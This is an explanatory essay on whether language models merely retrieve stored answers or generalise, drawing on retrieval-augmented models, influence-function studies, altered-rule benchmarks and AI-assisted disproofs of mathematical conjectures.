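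The usual measure of such predictions is perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means that the system is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia articles, adding a store of the model's own training data lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of about 3 billion, reached 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion without a store.

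Adding a store of the model's own training data improved its predictions, so the model had not already been retrieving everything useful from that data. It was evidently better at recognising which texts resemble each other than at reproducing what followed them. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the store helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly repeat the training data. The base model had only 247 million parameters, and a larger one would presumably have memorised more.

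Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, checked how much of the gain came from long repeated phrases. They removed from the store every passage that shared a run of eight or more words with the test text, along with the words around it. These are the perplexities, where lower is better:

| Test text | No store | Full store | Store without long repeats |
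|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| Books | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

About three quarters of the gain disappeared on Wikipedia, so most of it had come from something close to copying. About 85% remained on books, which repeat each other less. The neighbours helped there even though they shared no long phrase with the new text.

Retrieval can also help with grammar. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. On relative clauses with rare words, GPT-2 XL did so 41% of the time, worse than guessing, but 70% of the time when it had a store to retrieve from. On sentences with common words, the store raised its score only from 89% to 95%. The most useful neighbours had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence,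 while those that resembled it only in meaning mostly didn't help.

However, the benefit for rare words depends on the task. Liu and Kim cite a 2025 study by Nishida and colleagues that found that a store does not improve prediction of rare tokens themselves. A neighbour can show how a relative clause works without containing the rare word that comes next.

### Every trained network as a kernel machine

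A theorem by Pedro Domingos appears to imply that every language model is a retrieval system, even one without a store. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he showed that one can write a trained network's output as a weighted sum over its training examples. A kernel machine makes predictions this way, comparing the new input with each stored example and giving similar examples more influence.

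The proof follows how training changes a model:

1. For any input, one can calculate how much the model's output would change if each parameter rose slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient for that input.
2. When the model makes an error on a training example, the training procedure moves the parameters a small step along that example's gradient, in proportion to the error.
3. This step also changes the output for every other input. The change for a new input x is approximately the step size times the error times the dot product of the two gradients.
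4. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

final output(x) = initial output(x) + step size × Σ error × (gradient(x) · gradient(example))

The sum runs over all training examples at every step, and the formula becomes exact as the steps become infinitely small. The dot product acts as a similarity function. Two inputs are similar if adjusting the parameters to correct one also changes the output for the other.

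A tiny model shows why this doesn't amount to a lookup table. Suppose it has one parameter, w, and outputs w × x. It trains on two examples, in which 1 should give 2 and 2 should give 4, and w starts at 0. The gradient for an input x is simply x, so the similarity between two inputs is their product. Over the whole of training, the errors multiplied by the step size add up to 0.4 for the first example and 0.8 for the second. For the new input 100, the formula gives

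0.4 × (100 × 1) + 0.8 × (100 × 2) = 200

The model has learned to double numbers, so it answers 200 when given 100, even though 200 occurs in neither of its two stored examples and 100 is far from both. The answer is still a weighted sum over those examples, as the theorem requires.

A lookup table's designers fix its matching rule in advance, whereas a language model's similarity function is far more complicated and changes throughout training as the gradients change. Two sums can come to count as similar because the same method solves both, even if they share no digits. The theorem applies both to a network that has memorised random labels and to one that has learned arithmetic, so it doesn't show which kind of network a language model is.

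### A retriever without a store

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, built a system that is even harder to classify. They ran the nearest-neighbour search at each position in a large collection of text, leaving out the position itself, and recorded the probabilities that the neighbours produced. They then trained a small network to output the same probabilities from the embedding alone. Its training minimised

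0.4 × (difference from the neighbours' probabilities) + 0.6 × (error in predicting the actual next token)

In use, the system mixes this network's probabilities with the language model's, using the same formula as before. It does no searching and stores no pairs. For 5 billion tokens, 4 gigabytes of parameters replace a store of about 40 terabytes, and the system starts answering 5.6 times faster than one that searches. It raised the score on one set of web questions from 29.28% to 37.45%.

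Even without the store, the network may still rely on particular examples. Most of the 40 terabytes went on embeddings, not text. The network's four gigabytes come to 6.4 bits per token, and a token carries about four bits by the rough estimate used for Llama. In principle, then, the network has room for the whole text, unlike Llama 3.1 405B. But imitating a retriever doesn't make the network a copier. It has no recorded search result to return for a new context, so it must generalise from earlier results to estimate what a search would have found.

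MLP Memory is therefore not a retrieval system in the sense used for programs that store pairs, even though its developers trained it to behave like one. One can't tell from its parts whether a given answer depends on one remembered text or on a pattern common to thousands of texts.

### Tracing answers to documents

One way to find out is to estimate which training documents an answer depends on. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) using influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. The calculation compares gradients, much as Domingos's formula does, and corrects for how the parameters affect one another.

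Ruis and colleagues applied the method to 5 million documents and two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Some questions asked for facts, while others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents were largely different for each question. For the mathematical questions, the most influential documents seldom contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, and they often showed the procedure in a formula or in code.

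The same model thus seems to retrieve answers to some questions and apply procedures to others. The evidence is limited because influence functions give only estimates, the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, and the mathematics was easy. Documents outside the sample could have contained some of the answers, but that would not explain why questions with different answers depended on the same documents.

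Larger models also retrieve facts precisely. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether recent leading models reproduce the published properties of molecules digit by digit. It found significant retrieval in 89 of 264 tests in the main experiment, but in only 47 when the models used their lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning can therefore help a model recall a stored number, which fits Kambhampati's comparison with jogging one's memory. But the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens on the data they retrieved most, and the cause of the effect is unknown.

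### Which version survives

Language models retrieve whole answers for many facts and some familiar problems, but retrieval of this kind doesn't explain their answers in general. The models are too small to hold all their training text, and the mathematics answers in the tracing study depended mainly on documents that explained a method. The claim that they retrieve phrases describes their output fairly well but, as with any program that copies small pieces, doesn't explain how the model picks the right ones.

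The version of the retrieval claim that holds up is that language models store many methods and apply or combine them as problems require. It fits the tracing results and allows for new answers without assuming that a model understands every step it writes. It is also a much weaker criticism of language models than the word "retrieval" suggests, because applying a stored method to a new case is a form of generalisation.

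Chollet's stronger claim, that models can hardly combine their methods to handle unfamiliar problems, looks wrong for GPT-6 Astra. Kambhampati's claim is harder to dismiss. He told Quanta Magazine that most of the time reasoning models "probably are not learning the algorithm" and that they imitate its steps from an ever larger set of examples. A model that had only imitated the steps should become unreliable on problems much longer than its training examples, while one that had learned the algorithm should stay reliable as long as it had room to write.

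## Tasks whose answers could not have been stored

Researchers who suspect that a model imitates stored examples can test it without searching its training data, by giving it a task whose answer is unlikely to be there. Some change a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong, and others use problems that nobody has solved.

### The same sum in another base

Suppose a store holds the question "What is 45 + 36 in base 10?" with the reply "81", and somebody asks "What is 45 + 36 in base 9?" Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so one carries at nine instead of ten. Five plus six is eleven, or one nine and two, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Four, three and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 82.

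Counting numbers as words, the questions share six of their seven words, so their cosine is 6/7, or 0.86. A retrieval system that finds the stored question answers 81. It can be right only if its store also holds the altered question or if some other match happens to supply 82. A program with a general method of addition can answer both. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores on the two versions:

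share lost = (score on familiar version − score on altered version) / score on familiar version

A retrieval system that stores only the familiar answers loses 100% of its score when the task is altered, while a program that uses one method for both versions loses none. A loss in between measures how far a model relies on familiar cases, but only if the altered task is no harder and the model interprets the change correctly.

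### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four models, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks with the usual rules and with altered ones. They also checked whether the models understood each alteration by asking something much simpler that depended on it. Five of the tasks show the design:

| Task | Changed rule | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|
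| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next number after a given one |
| Working out what Python code prints | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | Look up an item in a list |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | Say where these pieces start |
| Placing the fingers for a guitar chord | One or two strings have a different tuning | Name the first three notes on each string |
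| Writing code that draws an object | The object is upside down or on its side | Add a line at the top of the picture |

In the Python task, for example, item 1 of the list "orange", "banana", "apple" is "banana" in ordinary Python and "orange" under the changed rule. According to *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay on this research, GPT-4 was very accurate with the ordinary rule and much less accurate with the changed one.

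The same happened across the 11 tasks. Accuracy at addition sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 had to draw objects upside down, the share of its drawing programs that were valid code fell from 99% to 62%. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024) reports that in chess, the models did no better than guessing once the pieces had swapped places. GPT-4 usually passed the checks that it understood the new rule, so it had not simply missed it. On most tasks, however, the models still beat guessing under the changed rules, which copying familiar answers would not explain.

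Comparing the altered versions with each other gives the best evidence that familiarity mattered. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one, so difficulty alone would probably have produced a different order. GPT-4 also placed guitar chords best in the altered tuning that guitarists use most.

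Another of the study's arguments is weaker. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to memorisation. But there are 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another, so it seems more likely that GPT-4 had a well-practised method for base 10 than that it had stored so many sums.

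### Changed names and figures

Changing a task's rules may make it harder, but a school word problem should need the same method when only its numbers change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

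They also made some questions longer. One asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24, and then adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 changes it to $18.

In a last version, the researchers added a detail that sounds relevant but changes nothing. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are rather small. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

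| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Gemma 2 9B lost 9% of its score when the names and numbers changed. A program that copied whole answers would have lost nearly all its score, because new numbers usually mean a new answer. The small drops may be due to chance. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and Phi-3-mini's drop is only 4.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their drops are not significant under a statistical test other researchers prefer.

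The extra clauses greatly lowered the small models' scores, but they also made the questions harder. Adding two clauses made no clear difference to the score of o1-preview, the strongest model in the study.

The irrelevant detail lowered every score in the table, and Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Numbers in school problems usually matter, so a model that has learned to use all of them will subtract the small kiwis, and a pupil might do so for the same reason.

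The result of one follow-up experiment is hard to explain as simple copying. Before asking the question with the irrelevant detail, the researchers showed the model eight solved versions of the same question without that detail. A program that copied the steps and put in the new numbers would have answered correctly, but several models improved little or not at all. Some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions did much better.

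### Planning with meaningless names

The models in those two studies are now old, and much stronger models have since been tested on planning problems. Kambhampati's group had found that GPT-4 did badly on such problems once the objects and actions had new names. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight types, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and pushing boxes around a grid. The largest block problems had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in an earlier test that researchers often use.

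In a second version of every problem, random strings replaced the names of all objects, actions and relations. The logical structure stayed the same, so an ordinary planning program, which ignores what names mean, solves exactly as many problems as before. Software checked every plan step by step.

| Program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
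| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 solved few of the ordinary problems and none when the words had no meaning, much as a program that matches words would. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, which had won a section of the 2023 international planning competition. It solved almost as many when the words had no meaning.

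Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate text shows that it often recognised the old puzzles behind the random names. It consistently identified four of the eight types from their structure alone, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, the random names should have lowered its score more on the types it didn't recognise. Its score fell by 5% on those, from 141 solved to 134, and by 7% on the types it recognised, from 104 to 97.

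Some models still make more errors when names are new. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in block-stacking problems a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no new names to 40.0% when all were new, a relative drop of 41%. The language model never refused to answer, but it produced more actions that were badly written or impossible at that point in the plan, so some of its errors may have come from mixing up unfamiliar names.

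### People find unfamiliar versions harder too

Most adults can add, but few could add in base 9 as quickly or as accurately as in base 10. Psychologists have found that people reason better about familiar situations. A lower score on an altered version of a task therefore doesn't show that a person lacks a general method, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard.

Wu and colleagues reply that people may do worse when time is short, but can often manage the altered task if they have time to think and revise. They offer this as a hypothesis, with support from cognitive science. They did not compare their models with people on the 11 tasks. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap in performance between base 10 and bases 9, 11 and 16, but did not close it.

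Extra time is a useful test because it does not help a retrieval system. Once the system has found the nearest stored question, waiting longer will not change its answer from 81 to 82. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, wrote many more tokens of intermediate text on the problems with random names than on the ordinary ones, and solved nearly as many. This is roughly what one would expect of a person applying a known method to unfamiliar material.

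### When "open" did not mean unsolved

An altered task may still have appeared somewhere in the training data. One safeguard is to use problems published after the model's training ended. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* reports an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before its training cutoff and none of ten from after it. A problem believed to be unsolved is an even better safeguard, unless someone has in fact solved it.

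In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fortune (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to The Decoder, "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* notes that Weil's colleague Mark Sellke had been more careful, describing the problems as "listed as open".

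GPT-5's work was useful, since recognising that an old paper answers a question can take real skill, but it was retrieval. The episode also shows that problems listed as unsolved can be an unreliable test, because the mathematical literature held more answers than the person who kept the list knew about.

### The unit distance problem

Seven months later an OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at that distance. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n such pairs.

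Erdős found that a larger distance does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a typical point has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs. By choosing better numbers as the grid grows, Erdős reached

n^(1 + C / log log n)

for some constant C. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one, not built for mathematics or for this problem.

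In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explained and simplified the proof. Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with other number systems, whose elements take more and more whole numbers to specify. Specialists already knew how to build such systems but had not used them to settle this problem.

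The model could not have copied a whole answer, because there was no disproof to copy. Bloom, who had exposed the mistake in October, was one of the nine. Imitating expert opinion would not have led it to the disproof either, because most experts thought the conjecture was true. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, observes that most of the model's intermediate text was a search for a counterexample.

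The disproof was also not an obvious next step from Erdős's grid. Sawin explains that the natural way to extend the grid is to pick one other number system and let the set of points grow. Every choice of system gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The improvement appears only if the number system keeps changing as the set grows. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited complexity, but did not find one.

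### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that move every point in space to a new position using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a rule stretches space around each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule doesn't fold or crush space at any point. The conjecture was that another rule of the same kind can then always undo the first.

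The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so no rule can undo it. Anyone can check this with a pencil. The rule moves a point (x, y, z) to a new position whose third coordinate is

2x − 3x²y − x³z

This is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) and also 0 at (0, 0, −1/4). The other two coordinates also agree. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

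Finding the counterexample was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that about 1,300 coefficients had to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so he thinks brute force was very unlikely to find the counterexample. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but not in two.

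The training data presumably described the problem as unsolved. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) recounts that a few days after the discovery, a blogger asked Claude whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". One would expect that reply from recall, but working on the mathematics had produced a different answer.

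The Jacobian result is less clear evidence of what a model can do alone, because Alpöge was working with Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who thinks the result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials". That may be a fair comment on how much mathematicians learned from it, but it doesn't affect whether the counterexample could have been copied.

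### New answers from known methods

Neither result rules out that the models recombined methods they had learned. Tao explains that one can build the counterexample by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which is school algebra. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into such a pair in three ways, so three points end up in the same place. But this explanation came only after the counterexample, and Tao's version still relies on what he calls miracles.

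In the unit distance paper, Melanie Matchett Wood notes that closely related ideas were already in the literature and that the model's paper did not cite them properly. She believes a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one. The Mathematical Association of America also notes that the model used known ideas, and adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

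Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts already know. Suppose somebody gives an expert hints, coded as a string of k bits, and the expert then needs time t to finish the proof. The expert could do without the hints by trying all 2ᵏ possible strings, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

With 10 bits there are about a thousand strings to try, and with 40 about a trillion. The hint "look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, although it was worth more here because hardly anyone expected it to work. Gowers guessed that the whole proof would need fairly few hints and the 2010s solution of a related Erdős problem many more. He called this wild speculation and expected AI to solve problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

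This measure is more informative than asking whether an answer is "really new". A copied answer needs only a hint about where to look, whereas the unit distance proof needed several hints, each leading to something known. Mathematicians often solve problems by combining methods in this way, and it counts as generalisation under the definition used so far because no stored item supplied the whole answer.

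One success shows that a model can do more than copy, but not how often it does so. Wood warns that the published result leaves out all the times AI wrongly claimed to have a proof.

### Conversation has no proof checker

People could verify the answer in both mathematical cases, but they can't verify most conversational replies this way. If a friend writes that she has lost her job, many replies are acceptable, and judges may disagree about which is best. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can automatically check a model's answers to millions of mathematical problems during training, but have no such check for whether a reply is tactful.

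A model that can disprove a conjecture may still use stock phrases when somebody needs comfort. The mathematical results show that the model does not do everything by retrieval, but they don't show how it produced a particular reply. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. The risk of being misled is greater in conversation, because judges in a Turing test have little evidence beyond whether a reply convinces them.

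Researchers can still use the idea behind the base 9 question by changing something said earlier in the conversation. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot offers walnut cake and lemon tart. In one conversation, a customer mentions at the start that her daughter is allergic to nuts, and in the other, that her daughter loves nuts and hates lemon. Both conversations then continue with the same twenty messages about parking and opening hours, and end with "Which dessert should I order for her?"

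The plain retrieval procedure uses only the last message, so it gives the same reply both times and can be right at most once. It would always get zero if it were scored like the earlier test of negation, which gives a point only when both versions are right. A retrieval system that adds keywords from earlier messages might do better, but the keyword "nuts" would not distinguish the two conversations because it occurs in both.

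Such a test doesn't require people to agree on what makes a good reply, because the judge only checks which dessert the program recommended. It measures whether a reply depends on what the customer said, but not tact or humour. Researchers could put more messages between the remark about nuts and the question to find out how long a conversation has to be before the model recommends the same dessert to both customers.
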